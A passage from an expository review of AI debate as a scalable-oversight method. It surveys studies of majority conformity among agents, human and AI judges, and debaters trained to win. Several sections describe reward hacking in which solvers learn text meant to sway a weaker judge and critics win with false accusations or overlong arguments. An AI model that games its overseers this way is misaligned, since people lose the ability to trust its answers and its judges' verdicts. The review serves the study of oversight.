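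Hu, Shen and Lakshmipathi also looked at when debate helped. They first sampled three answers from Llama to questions that required combining several facts. In the 74 cases where all three answers differed, debate corrected sixteen wrong answers and made two right answers wrong. Where at least two answers agreed, debate did slightly more harm than good. This fits Yoa and colleagues' argument that models should discuss a question only when they are unsure of it. But majority voting is a weak baseline when no two answers match, and debating only in those cases would miss the questions on which every copy of the model makes the same mistake.

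These tests involved fairly small models and questions with a definite answer. The best current models get most such questions right, which leaves debate little to improve. The tests therefore can't show whether stronger models would gain more from discussing harder problems.

### Following the majority

Debate could fail to improve on a vote because the agents give in to the majority instead of weighing its reasons. Bertalanič and Fortuna found that agents in a debate ended up with the previous round's most common answer in up to 85.5 per cent of cases. Not all of these agents necessarily gave in, since the most common answer is often right and some may have held it already. The loss of right answers is stronger evidence that agents give in. When ten copies of Ministral debated mathematics problems, at least one copy had the right answer to 53 per cent of them, but the group chose it for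 only 21 per cent. Copies that had the right answer abandoned it 70 per cent of the time after reading the others.

Wu, Li and Li (2025), in *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?*, studied the process with logic puzzles in which knights always tell the truth, knaves always lie, and spies may do either. Three models had to work out who was who from the characters' statements. They discussed one character at a time and revised their answers after each discussion. Two of the stronger models escaped a wrong majority they were part of 34.4 and 30.0 per cent of the time, while a weak model did so only 3.6 per cent of the time. Wu and colleagues attribute this to majority pressure, but the weak model may have been unable to solve the puzzle. The rare cases in which a model escaped a wrong majority contributed most to the final score.

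Teams in this study went from solving 17 per cent of the four-character puzzles to 69 per cent, and from 3 to 36 per cent of the eight-character ones. But the study didn't test how well the models would do if they spent the same effort working alone. The initial vote was also an easy baseline to beat. On the four-character puzzles, the average model alone solved 35 per cent, twice as many as the vote. The vote decided each character's role separately, so it could combine parts of different solutions into one that made no sense. The discussion may well have helped, but nobody can tell from these figures how much of the gain came from going through the puzzle again one character at a time.

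Following a majority can be reasonable. Suppose an engineer who is right 70 per cent of the time finds that four equally accurate colleagues have independently reached the opposite verdict. By Condorcet's reasoning, the colleagues are right with a probability of about 93 per cent, so the engineer should usually give way. The reasoning fails if the four colleagues copied one another or all learned from the same faulty textbook. In a multi-agent debate, this problem gets worse with every round, because the first answers may be independent evidence but later ones partly repeat them. *Judging with Many Minds* (2025) found that debate among AI judges significantly amplified their biases in the first round, with little sign of recovery afterwards.

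People sometimes give in to a majority even when they have good evidence of their own. In the 1950s, the psychologist Solomon Asch asked participants which of three lines was as long as a fourth. People working alone almost never got it wrong. Each participant sat with a group of Asch's assistants, who on some trials all gave the same wrong answer aloud. Participants agreed with the assistants in about 37 per cent of their answers on those trials, though roughly a quarter of them never did. When one assistant gave the right answer, participants conformed only about a quarter as often. Asch's results are better evidence of pressure than the logic puzzles, because almost all his participants could have answered correctly alone. But the groups exchanged no arguments, so his experiments don't show what happens when a majority has to give reasons.

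### When people discuss before they pool

Jan Lorenz and colleagues (2011), in *How Social Influence Can Undermine the Wisdom of Crowd Effect*, showed that a group can lose its independence without any pressure to conform. They paid 144 students in Zurich for accurate estimates of facts about Switzerland, such as its population density. The students worked in groups of twelve and estimated each quantity five times. Between attempts, some saw the other members' estimates, some saw only the average, and the rest saw neither. Much like the agents in the urn model, the students who saw others' estimates or their average didn't see the reasons for them. These students' estimates moved closer together and they became more confident, but their groups became no more accurate.

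*Aggregated Knowledge from a Small Number of Debates Outperforms the Wisdom of Large Crowds* (Navajas et al., 2018) reported a very different result. Navajas and colleagues asked 5,180 people at a live event in Buenos Aires general-knowledge questions, such as the height of the Eiffel Tower. People first answered alone, then formed groups of five, discussed some of the questions and agreed on an estimate for each. The average of the groups' estimates was substantially more accurate than the average of the initial individual estimates. Combining the estimates of just four groups, or twenty people, was more accurate than averaging the answers of thousands of people who had answered alone.

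This is hard to explain if discussion adds nothing to pooling. Once a crowd numbers in the thousands, almost all the remaining error in its average is shared, so more independent guesses won't remove it. The groups must have corrected some of that shared error, perhaps because somebody remembered a useful fact or pointed out that a popular guess was absurd. Unlike the students in Zurich, the people in Buenos Aires could give reasons, although the two experiments also differed in group size and in how many times people revised their answers. The groups in Buenos Aires didn't influence one another, so the other groups' errors could still offset a mistake made by one. The experiment therefore counts against the strong form of the independent-answers view, at least for people, but supports its advice to keep some answers separate.

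Yoa and colleagues tried something similar with AI. In their method, one model answers alone and consults others only if it is unsure. A single run solved 87.2 per cent of 500 mathematics problems, and a vote among five separate runs solved 88.0 per cent. An ordinary vote among seven answers, which used about the same amount of text as the five runs, solved 86.4 per cent. Discussing first and then voting thus solved eight more problems than voting alone, a difference that is far smaller than the effect in Buenos Aires and could easily be due to chance.

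## Whether a judge who knows less picks the true side

A vote among independent answers can't help much when most of the voters are wrong. A judged debate might, but only if a debater defending the right answer usually beats an equally skilled opponent. The general account predicts that this will happen with any judge who can check a small claim. The cognitive version of the human-specific account gives a reason to expect it with human judges but not with AI judges. On the independent-answers view, an opponent should help the judge no more than a second opinion would.

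Researchers have mostly tested this with *prompted* debaters, language models instructed to argue for an answer but not trained to win. Training debaters on the judge's verdicts could make the judge either more or less accurate.

### Debates about a hidden story

The first experiments found no benefit from debate. Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, hired writers to argue for a right and a wrong answer to questions about science-fiction stories, and to support each argument with quotations. Judges had 90 seconds with the story and this material. They did best when they saw the quotations without the arguments. Their *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022) added a reply to each argument and gave judges up to five minutes. Judges were right 74.8 per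 cent of the time when they saw only the quotations and 72.2 per cent when they also read the arguments and replies, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

In both studies, judges could look things up in the story. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, withheld the story, so judges saw only what the debaters chose to quote. The debaters and judges were nineteen people at New York University, most of them experienced in competitive debating. Judges were right in 84 per cent of debates and 74 per cent of consultancies, where they heard a single adviser. The comparison is imperfect because the researchers added consultancy only in the last months of the study, when the participants were somewhat different.

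When GPT-4 replaced the human debaters, the difference disappeared: judges were right in 78 per cent of debates and 80 per cent of consultancies. GPT-4 argued unconvincingly for wrong answers. When it was the consultant, judges were right 87 per cent of the time if it defended the wrong answer and 74 per cent if it defended the right one.

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) improved language models' arguments by generating sixteen versions of each and keeping the most persuasive. With these arguments, debate clearly helped both human and language model judges pick the true answer.

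| Judge | No help | Consultancy | Debate | Judge reads the story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 48% | 54% | 76% | 92.5% |
| Human | 60% | 78% | 88% | not tested |

Khan and colleagues also measured directly how much it helps a debater to argue for the truth, using a tournament among twenty versions of the AI debater. Debaters were more persuasive when they defended the right answer, and the gap was wider for the more persuasive ones. Judges became more accurate as persuasiveness increased when two equally skilled debaters opposed each other, but less accurate when a consultant argued unopposed.

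### What hiding the story contributes

Part of debate's success here may have come from the extra information it gave the judge. Debate closed a little over 60 per cent of the gap between AI judges who had no help and those who read the story. A program also checked the debaters' quotations against the text, so they were guaranteed to be genuine. Debaters could leave out a damaging passage but couldn't invent a helpful one, much as players in the early digit experiment couldn't lie about a pixel. Most questions that developers want debate to settle don't come with facts guaranteed in this way.

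In the New York study, debate beat consultancy even though debaters revealed less of the story, 3.5 per cent on average against the consultants' 5.8 per cent. Judges of debates had quotations chosen by both sides. In 52 per cent of the consultancies that ended in a wrong verdict, the judge never got the decisive evidence from the consultant, who had a reason to withhold it. An opponent could have quoted it. Supplying evidence in this way helps the judge, but it doesn't tell us whether an opponent helps a judge who already has all the evidence and struggles with the reasoning.

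In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) compared the two situations using nine sets of questions. In three sets, the debaters had an article that the judge couldn't see. In the other six, which included mathematics, logic and science, the debaters' only advantage was their ability. Debate beat consultancy in both situations. When the article was hidden, debate also beat the judge answering alone, except with the weakest of the four AI judges.

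Most of that second advantage disappeared when there was no hidden article. On the text-only questions, GPT-3.5 did slightly better with a debate than alone, and the gain for Gemini Pro 1.0 could have been chance. The weakest judge did worse with a debate, and so did a judge that was the same model as the debaters. Kenton and colleagues suggest that the weakest judge couldn't make use of the arguments, while the strongest had no stronger model to learn from. Like Khan and colleagues, they found that the true side had an advantage, but on questions with nothing hidden, that advantage didn't clearly grow with the debaters' skill.

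Debate changed which mistakes the judges made. When a lone adviser could choose which answer to defend, judges believed it about equally often whether its answer was correct or incorrect. When an opponent had to argue for the other answer, judges rejected far more of the incorrect answers, but they also rejected some correct ones.

### People judging unfamiliar facts

The AI judges in these experiments stood in for people, so researchers also needed to test people on questions where nobody had hidden a document. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, collected 507 human judgments in five experiments on little-known scientific and technological developments. Participants, who had agreed not to look anything up, chose between a true statement and a false one, read a short debate between two copies of Claude Opus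 4.5, and chose again. In one question, the true statement was that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, and the false one was that it paid for exploratory research and then decided the idea wasn't viable.

Of the 92 people in the main debate experiment, 38 (41.3 per cent) were right before reading the debate and 53 (57.6 per cent) were right afterwards. Nineteen people corrected a mistake and four abandoned a right answer. Among the 80 people who questioned a single consultant, the number who were right fell from 41 to 39, but their average confidence rose from 57 to 73 out of 100. The debate readers' confidence rose from 58 to 68. This fits poorly with the preference version of the human-specific account, because the consultant raised people's confidence more than the debate did, even though only the debate improved their accuracy.

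Nineteen debate readers switched from wrong to right, and four switched from right to wrong. The group started below 50 per cent, so some readers might have improved through confused guessing. But if the nineteen corrections had been lucky guesses, we would expect about thirteen people to have switched from right to wrong.

The size of the gain is less certain than its direction. Two other groups read debates before discussing them. Reading the debate raised accuracy from 52.0 to 63.0 per cent in one group and from 50.5 to 54.3 per cent in the other, but neither rise was statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. The average gain across all three groups is about ten points. In the main experiment, 39 of the 92 people still chose the wrong one of the two statements after reading the debate.

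Carro and colleagues also report that the benefit carried over to related questions, but the evidence is weak. In that experiment, 89 people read a debate about one statement and then answered a different question on the same topic. They were right 58.4 per cent of the time, which was not significantly better than chance.

### Judges with opinions of their own

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) studied judgements about COVID-19, a subject on which people have strong feelings. They recruited 34 people whose views on the disease matched the scientific consensus and 34 sceptics, and asked them whether particular claims about it were true, such as the claim that homemade cloth masks filter the air less well than surgical ones. The debaters and consultants were copies of GPT-4o with access to reference sources. The participants judged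 448 debates and 448 consultancies.

| Judges | Debate: before | Debate: after | Consultancy: before | Consultancy: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mainstream views | 64.2% | 71.1% | 63.4% | 55.9% |
| Sceptical views | 62.0% | 69.0% | 59.3% | 64.3% |
| All | 63.2% | 70.1% | 61.4% | 60.0% |

In Rahman and colleagues' table, debate helped both mainstream judges and sceptics by seven points. They emphasise that debate's lead over consultancy was larger for mainstream judges (15.2 points) than for sceptics (4.7 points, not statistically significant), but the leads differ because consultancy harmed the mainstream judges. When a consultant argued against an answer they had got right, mainstream judges kept it 39.5 per cent of the time and sceptics 60.9 per cent. Perhaps a single misleading expert can more easily fool people who usually trust experts.

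Judges' confidence was also a better guide to their accuracy after debates than after consultancies. On a standard measure of error, where lower is better, they scored 0.231 after debates and 0.335 after consultancies. A judge who always claimed to be 50 per cent sure would have scored 0.25, which is better than the judges did after consultancies.

Debate therefore helped despite judges' strong prior opinions, but judges have other weaknesses. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) found, with 369 participants, that rhetorical manipulation moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used it, whether or not that side was right. An effect of that size could cancel the seven points that debate added in the COVID-19 study.

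### AI judges of the same debates

Carro and colleagues gave their debates to AI judges as well. These are the results for six of the models when they received no instructions about what to believe:

| Judge | Before the debate | After the debate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% |
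| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Only the rise for GPT-5.2 and the fall for Gemma, a very small model, were statistically significant. Two other small models also became less accurate. Debate generally didn't make the AI judges more accurate, but the five larger ones were still right far more often than the people. They presumably knew most of the facts from their training, so they had little to learn from the debates. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it supplies information the judge lacks. This would also explain why debate helped Khan and colleagues' AI judges so much, since they couldn't have known what happened in the story.

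Carro and colleagues made AI judges more like the human participants by instructing them to hold a true or a false belief about each general topic, such as whether supersonic aircraft exist. Accuracy before the debate fell to about 50 per cent. Reading the debate raised it to 60.9 per cent for GPT-4o and 60.1 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro, but made no significant difference for the other three larger models. The instructions told the models to answer from the assigned point of view, but also to revise it if the debate gave them good enough reason, so a model that didn't change its answers may have been following the first of these instructions.

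Rahman and colleagues also had AI judges take on human points of view by giving each one a description of a participant's age, politics and COVID-19 beliefs. These judges were right after 78.5 per cent of debates when the debaters also knew the description. GPT-4o without a description was right after 69.8 per cent, about the same as people. Assigned beliefs made AI judges more accurate in this study and much less accurate in the other, so AI judges with assigned beliefs are a doubtful substitute for human judges with real opinions. Rahman and colleagues' tests on claims about climate change used only AI judges.

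### Panels of judges

Asking several judges can improve on a single judge who is right only 60 per cent of the time after a debate. Carro and colleagues grouped people who had read the same debate into 72 panels of three. The majority was right in 43.1 per cent of panels before the debate and 62.5 per cent afterwards, or 65.3 per cent when more confident judges' votes counted for more. The improvement over a single judge is about what Condorcet's formula predicts, since three independent judges who are each right 60 per cent of the time produce a correct majority 65 per cent of the time.

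Discussion among the judges did not improve their accuracy. In the group whose accuracy rose from 52.0 to 63.0 per cent after reading a debate, people then discussed it in a chat room for three to ten minutes, after which 62.2 per cent were right. Discussing the debate with two AI models instead also made little difference. The independent-answers view predicts the result for discussion among judges, but the gain from reading the debate is harder to explain on that view.

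Panels of AI judges showed the same weakness as the multi-agent debates in which models gave in to a majority. Carro and colleagues built panels of three or seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4, some instructed to hold the true general belief and some the false one. Voting brought no significant improvement, and seven judges did no better than three. When three copies had to reach a consensus, discussion lowered accuracy from 49.0 to 44.0 per cent.

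Discussion helped when the panel members differed. The accuracy of panels of seven judges drawn from five different models rose from 58.3 to 64.3 per cent during deliberation, whereas panels of seven identical models got slightly worse. In the identical panels, outnumbered judges gave up a right answer 16.5 per cent of the time and a wrong one only 8.6 per cent of the time. In the mixed panels, they gave up a right answer 11.1 per cent of the time and a wrong one 27.8 per cent of the time, so the right answer had an advantage there. The members of the mixed panels also received different personal descriptions, and nobody has yet tested whether the variety of models or of descriptions made the difference.

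### When a critic helps the judge

In the results so far, debates in which nothing was hidden helped some AI judges and hurt others, and it isn't clear why. Elasky and colleagues have made the most detailed attempt to explain this. In their experiments, a critic may accept or reject a proposed solution, and the judge sees the whole problem and the whole solution. In May 2026 they reported results for five pairs of models on 976 programming problems and 120 visual puzzles. In each pair, the stronger model wrote the solutions and acted as critic, and the weaker model was the judge. A June update, *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), added competition mathematics.

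The scores below run from 0 to 1 and give right and wrong solutions equal weight. The columns show what the judge saw.

| Task | Stronger model / judge | Solution only | Solution and its author's defence | Solution and one critique | Full debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro / 3 Flash | 0.719 | 0.766 | 0.896 | 0.906 |
| Puzzles | Opus 4.6 / 4.5 | 0.621 | 0.615 | 0.761 | 0.773 |
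| Programming | Qwen3.5 122B / 35B | 0.661 | 0.692 | 0.846 | 0.833 |
| Programming | gpt-oss 120B / 20B | 0.789 | 0.777 | 0.773 | 0.791 |
| Programming | Qwen3.5 35B / Qwen3 4B | 0.729 | 0.741 | 0.752 | 0.739 |
| Mathematics | Qwen3.5 122B / 35B | 0.641 | 0.535 | 0.709 | 0.690 |
| Mathematics | gpt-oss 120B / 20B | 0.750 | 0.682 | 0.727 | 0.746 |
| Mathematics | Qwen3.5 35B / Qwen3 4B | 0.625 | 0.541 | 0.625 | 0.575 |

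In May, Elasky and colleagues compared full debate with the author's one-sided defence. Debate brought gains of 14 to 16 points out of 100 in three of the five pairings and no gain in the other two. The gain for the larger Qwen models on programming halved to about seven points when the judge received simpler instructions. Where debate helped, judges accepted 7 to 10 percentage points fewer of the wrong solutions and rejected right ones about as often as before.

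The June update reports five gains among the eight rows. One of them, for gpt-oss on mathematics, depends on the choice of comparison, because that judge did just as well when it saw only the solution. Debate showed a clear gain over the solution alone in four of the eight rows. In mathematics, the author's defence misled all three judges, so part of debate's benefit there came from correcting errors that a developer could have avoided by leaving the defence out.

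Rebuttals made no measurable difference. In the three pairings that gained in May, judges gave the same verdict with and without rebuttals in 94 to 99 per cent of cases. Kenton and colleagues had likewise found three rounds no better than one. Most of the benefit therefore came from one critique, without any exchange of arguments. Debate in this form resembles the second opinion of the independent-answers view, except that the critic examined a particular solution. On programming problems, adding advice from a second independent consultant did not close the gap with debate.

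According to Elasky and colleagues, a judge gains from a critic when the critic is better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge also checks what the critic says. In all five pairings, the critic was better at checking solutions than at writing them, but two pairings gained nothing. In those two, the critic classified solutions about as well as the judge did alone, and the judge, gpt-oss, did less of its own checking when it had a critic. In transcripts that ended in a correct verdict, it had worked through the problem for itself in 67 to 82 per cent of cases without a critic, but in only 16 to 31 per cent with one. The successful judges did so in at least 78 per cent of cases with or without a critic.

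The first condition has better support than the second. In the May experiments, every pairing met both conditions or neither, so the results can't show whether a judge with a good critic also needs to check claims. A judge who copied the critic would get the critic's score, and the successful judges came within three points of it. In the June update, the larger Qwen judge's recall, roughly the share of cases it got right, fell from 0.875 to 0.466 when the critic was wrong. Elasky and colleagues conclude that the judges were probably just approving the critic's opinion much of the time. Some of the fall is expected, because the problems a critic gets wrong tend to be hard.

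Copying does no harm if the critic is honest, and this critic had no side to defend and so no incentive to be dishonest. In the comments on the update, a researcher who had worked on earlier debate experiments objected that this was a more elaborate way of marking answers, not an adversarial debate. Elasky and colleagues accepted that the format wasn't adversarial and said they wanted to test a competitive version too. The same researcher suspected that the scoring method favoured debate. The five gains are smaller when measured by plain accuracy, between 2.5 and 10.9 percentage points, but all remain statistically significant.

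The human debates in New York went wrong in similar ways. Michael and colleagues examined the debates that ended in a wrong verdict and often found more than one fault. In 46 per cent of them, the honest debater did not use important evidence from the story, which left the judge with too little information. In 38 per cent, the honest debater made a clear argument but the judge overlooked it. A quarter of the wrong verdicts came from judges who stopped after a single round, before either side could answer the other. Replies may therefore matter more when the debaters hold evidence that the judge can't see, because a debater can introduce a new quotation in a reply.

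On tasks with an answer key, a developer can test for both conditions before relying on a debate. The critic and the judge can each classify the same solutions separately, which shows whether the critic correctly classifies any that the judge gets wrong. Giving the judge some false criticisms would then show whether it checks them. Elasky and colleagues' transcripts of correct verdicts can't establish this. On tasks without a key, the developer would have to assume that a critic that is better than the judge at programming is also better at assessing, say, a plan for a scientific experiment.

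## What happens when AI debaters are trained to win

The critics that Elasky and colleagues tested were not rewarded according to the verdict. If a developer uses debate verdicts as training rewards, training will favour whatever wins. A format that works with debaters that weren't trained to win may then fail, because training can teach debaters to make arguments that persuade a particular judge whether or not they are true.

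### Being right and being judged right

Suppose a judge accepts or rejects a model's solutions to mathematics problems. Half the solutions are right, and the judge accepts 80 per cent of those. Another 40 per cent are plainly wrong, and the judge accepts 20 per cent of those. The remaining 10 per cent are wrong but convincing, and the judge accepts 95 per cent of those. A crude simulation of training multiplies the share of each kind of solution by its acceptance rate, rescales the shares to total 100 per cent, and repeats.

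| Rounds of training | Solutions the judge accepts | Solutions that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 58% | 50% |
| 2 | 81% | 75% |
| 10 | 88% | 47% |
| 20 | 93% | 14% |

At first, training mostly removes the plainly wrong solutions, so both figures rise. After that, the score can rise further only if convincing wrong solutions replace right ones. A developer without an answer key would see only the middle column and think training was going well.

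Real training may favour tricks even more, because one trick can work on every question while a piece of mathematics helps with only a few. Kenton and colleagues found signs of this when they trained a model on a fifth of their usual problems. Its skill at satisfying the judge carried over to new problems better than its skill at mathematics did.

A critic could help by exposing the convincing wrong solutions. If it cut their acceptance rate from 95 to 50 per cent, correct solutions would be accepted most often and training would keep favouring them. But the critic is being trained too, and it gets the same reward whether the solution it gets rejected is correct or wrong.

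### Early attempts with hidden stories

NYU's Alignment Research Group set out to train debaters and test whether debate could withstand this pressure. In its preliminary results, judges became more accurate as the debaters became more skilful. But judges improved in the same way in comparison conditions that lacked debate's distinctive features, so the group couldn't attribute the improvement to debate.

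In *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) trained a small model to argue for assigned answers about stories that the AI judge couldn't see. This training raised the judge's accuracy by four percentage points. Consultants trained to persuade the same judge without an opponent also became more persuasive, but the judge became no more accurate.

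After training, the debaters quoted almost twice as many words from the stories. Debaters who did better with the training judge also tended to do better with a different AI judge (a correlation of 0.98). The correlation was only 0.51 for consultants, who had apparently learned what worked on the training judge in particular.

Letting debaters answer each other seems to have contributed little to judges' accuracy. Across all stages of training, judges were right 68 per cent of the time with one consultant and 77 per cent with a debate. When they read speeches from two consultants who had never seen each other's arguments, they were right 75 per cent of the time. Because the experimenters assigned the sides, the study couldn't show whether training makes a model more likely to choose the right answer itself.

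### A solver and a critic with a weaker judge

In August 2026, Kenton and colleagues reported training a single Gemini model to play both a solver and a critic, on problems similar to those in a difficult American school mathematics competition. The solver wrote a solution, the critic argued against it, and a smaller Gemini model judged whether the final answer was right. The judge, which stayed the same throughout, could solve about 67 per cent of the test problems on its own. The solver started slightly below that level and soon passed it.

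The solver's reward was the share $r$ of the judge's eight verdicts that favoured it, and the critic's reward was $1 - r$, so each could gain only at the other's expense (a *constant-sum* game). Kenton and colleagues compared this method with a baseline without a critic and with training that rewarded the solver for matching the true answers. Only the last of the three used the answer key in training.

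As in the original proposal for debate, only the solver's first answer matters after training. In a post about the work, Kenton and colleagues compare the critic to a defence attorney, who makes the strongest case whether or not the client is guilty. They accept that the critic may lie, as long as the solver's answers get better.

In the baseline, the reward kept rising while accuracy rose, peaked and then fell, much as in the table above. The solver had learned to write text meant to sway the judge instead of solving the problem. When training was 30 per cent complete, about nine in ten solutions used one such tactic. The judge's written assessments also shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. With a critic, the solver still took mathematical shortcuts, but it didn't develop the same tactics. The reward rose less, and accuracy levelled off near its peak instead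 of falling.

To measure the judge's reliability, Kenton and colleagues used the *Matthews correlation coefficient*:

$$\frac{ad - bc}{\sqrt{(a+b)(c+d)(a+c)(b+d)}}.$$

Here $a$ and $b$ are the numbers of right solutions the judge accepts and rejects, and $c$ and $d$ are the numbers of wrong solutions it accepts and rejects. A perfect judge scores 1, and one whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth scores 0. Suppose 70 of 100 solutions are right. A judge that accepts 60 of those and 10 of the wrong ones scores 0.52. A judge that accepts 69 of the right ones and 29 of the wrong ones scores 0.06, although 70 per cent of its verdicts are correct. Kenton and colleagues counted a fall in this score during training as reward hacking. The score fell steadily in the baseline and stayed stable for much longer with a critic.

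| Training | Peak accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge with critic | 74.7% |
| True answers | 77.3% |

Debate therefore recovered about 45 per cent of the gap between training on the judge's verdicts and training on the true answers (2.11 points out of 4.67). That share is uncertain because Kenton and colleagues trained on the true answers only once. If another run had peaked a point higher, the share would have been 37 per cent. They also pooled three baseline runs and four debate runs with different settings. They acknowledge that their estimate of a 99.9 per cent chance that debate has the higher peak is too confident, because they treated several attempts at the same problem as independent.

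Debate's lasting accuracy matters more than its two extra points, because a developer needs an answer key to know when the baseline has peaked and stop training there. Debate needed more training to peak, partly because half of each batch went to training the critic, but a developer who trained for too long would lose much less accuracy than with the baseline.

### Weaker judges and an extra reply

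Kenton and colleagues also weakened the judge by stopping it from reasoning before it answered and limiting its response to fewer than fifty words, so it could seldom solve a problem itself. The baseline hacked this judge very quickly. Adding a critic slowed the decline, and letting the solver reply to the critic slowed it further. With that reply, the solver became almost as accurate as it had been with the normal judge and a critic but no reply.

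The solver's extra reply made no difference with the normal judge, which stayed reliable without it. This may help explain why rebuttals added so little in experiments with untrained debaters, though those debaters also hadn't been trained to bluff. Against the weakened judge, the critic relied mainly on false accusations that the judge tended to accept. When the judge also saw the solver's reply, it focused more on the mathematics, even though the replies became increasingly aggressive.

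Rewards influenced the models' behavior much more than instructions did. Kenton and colleagues told some critics to confirm correct solutions and others to present the strongest evidence against every solution. By the end of training, both behaved in the same adversarial way. They also told some solvers to give wrong answers. These solvers were far less accurate at first but reached a similar peak accuracy to the others, presumably because it was easier to win by solving the problem than by defending a mistake. That is encouraging for debate, but an instruction to mislead may be much easier to train away than a goal the model acquired in earlier training.

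### Why the critic needed a word limit

These results depended on limiting the length of the critic's arguments. In preliminary runs without a limit, the critiques grew longer, and because the judge was biased towards long arguments, the critic soon won on almost every problem. Kenton and colleagues report that the solver's accuracy then collapsed. The solver has very little to learn from when right and wrong solutions both lose almost every time.

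The critic also has an advantage because it moves second. It can fit its attack to a specific solution, while the solver must write one that will survive any attack. Kenton and colleagues restored the balance by limiting the critic to 50, 100 or 150 words and reducing its reward in proportion to the number of words over the limit. The limit did not apply to its private reasoning. At 150 words the critic occasionally dominated again, but the solver's accuracy remained stable.

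A length limit that stops the critic from overwhelming the judge can also stop it from explaining a subtle mistake. The critic can report the wrong unit in line 23 of the footbridge calculation in ten words, but it might need three hundred to explain why two individually reasonable assumptions can't both hold. Kenton and colleagues consider this a serious drawback, and they think debate training probably leads to hacking the judge unless the rules restrict the players.

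In a separate test, the researchers used the answer key to reward a critic for bringing this judge to the correct verdict, whether that meant defending a solution or attacking it. The critic was slow to learn how to do this. When they rewarded it for classifying the solutions itself, it learned to do so reasonably well, so it could often recognise the right verdict but not get the judge to accept it.

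### When accuracy rises but the judge gets worse

Kenton and colleagues contrast their results with those of another team that used a similar design at about the same time. That team's solver also became more accurate, but its critic learned to exploit the judge with spurious criticisms, and the judge became less reliable.

A less reliable judge can still train a better solver. Suppose a harsh critic gets the judge to accept only 40 per cent of right solutions and 10 per cent of wrong ones. The judge now rejects most right solutions, but the average reward for a right solution is still four times that for a wrong one. Arcadia Alignment, a research group that studies debate, also says that the judge's signal only has to be informative on average. A developer who needed the individual verdicts, for example to decide whether to use a particular answer, would be much worse off.

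Kenton and colleagues suggest that the results differed because the other team's model could already solve most of its problems and its judge could already assess them, which left little to learn. They think this is why the other team artificially shortened the model's private reasoning. Their own experiment used harder problems and more capable models. This explanation may be partly right, but they haven't tested it, and their own critic hacked the judge on hard problems until they limited its words. The critic's freedom may matter more than the difficulty of the problems.

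### Whether the critic has to be trained

If competition protects the judge, training the critic should matter. In 2026, Arcadia Alignment looked for this effect using a substitute for training that takes fewer resources. For each question, a model wrote 50 solutions and 50 critiques of each. After reading a critique, a weaker model estimated the chance that the solution was right. Choosing the solution with the highest estimate imitates training the solver, and choosing the critique that most lowers the estimate imitates training the critic.

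On programming problems without a critic, selecting more strongly for solutions the judge approved of raised its approval but lowered accuracy. Adding a single ordinary critique removed this effect. Using the most damaging of ten critiques instead added almost no further benefit on the programming problems, visual puzzles or formal proofs. Letting the solver write more reasoning worked better than debate on the proofs, but worse on the programming problems and puzzles.

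In one of the programming problems, a strong critique convinced the judge to reject an incorrect solution, but it did so with a wrong calculation. In the problem's simplest version, someone starts at the middle of three points in a row and steps at random to a neighbouring point until they have visited both ends. The first step reaches one end, and getting from there to the other end takes four more steps on average, so the answer is five. The proposed formula gave six. A weak critique also calculated six and concluded that the formula matched the answer only by accident. The strong critique calculated four and concluded that the formula was wrong. The judge's estimate of the probability that the solution was right was 59 per cent after the weak critique and zero after the strong one.

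A follow-up by one of the researchers found that averaging the judge's estimates over many ordinary critiques helped a great deal, while selecting the harshest critique helped noticeably only on programming problems with a rebuttal. That favours the independent-answers view, because averaging uses the critics as a panel and doesn't require them to compete. But the main experiments covered only 28 questions, and effects of selection were hard to detect. Choosing among ready-made critiques also can't produce a trick that none of them contains, or one that a model learns on one question and uses on the next.

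Two other results suggest that training the critic does matter. In preliminary tests by Kenton and colleagues, debates with critics that didn't learn did no better than the baseline. In *RLAC*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that trained critics were more effective than fixed ones in a stricter game. Their critic must name one specific flaw, such as a false statement in a biography or an input on which a program fails. An outside checker then tests the claim, and the critic earns a reward only if the flaw is real. With this method, 88.9 per cent of the facts in a model's eight-sentence biographies were correct, against 86.7 per cent for a rival method that checked every fact and needed almost six times as many checks. Because the critic gains nothing by bluffing, it doesn't need a word limit to keep it from persuading the judge. But developers want debate mainly for tasks where no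 such checker exists.

### What competition protects

In Kenton and colleagues' main experiment, having an opposing debater protected an AI judge from being misled. This is hard to reconcile with the strongest form of the human-specific account, which holds that a machine would gain nothing from debate. The result could still fit the cognitive version, because the judge had learned from human writing and may have picked up human weaknesses, including being impressed by long arguments.

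The independent-answers view also doesn't easily explain the baseline, where the judge still gave eight verdicts on every solution but averaging them didn't prevent reward hacking. A solver trained against the judge learns to exploit the judge's habitual mistakes, which averaging can't cancel. A critic can point out some of these mistakes. A second judge with different weaknesses might too, but Kenton and colleagues didn't test one using the same amount of compute.

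The general account fits the results best, as long as it isn't taken to mean that opposition is enough by itself. The incentive that made the critic look for errors also made it invent them, and the judge couldn't always tell real errors from invented ones. Even rules that favour honesty in theory may not produce it in training. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained very small models to play prover-estimator debate, and the models settled into strategies that were uninformative or exploited the other side's weaknesses. They blame a mismatch between the game's incentives and the strategies that training can find. But the models may simply have been too weak, since the one playing the estimator sometimes failed to state a valid probability even before training.

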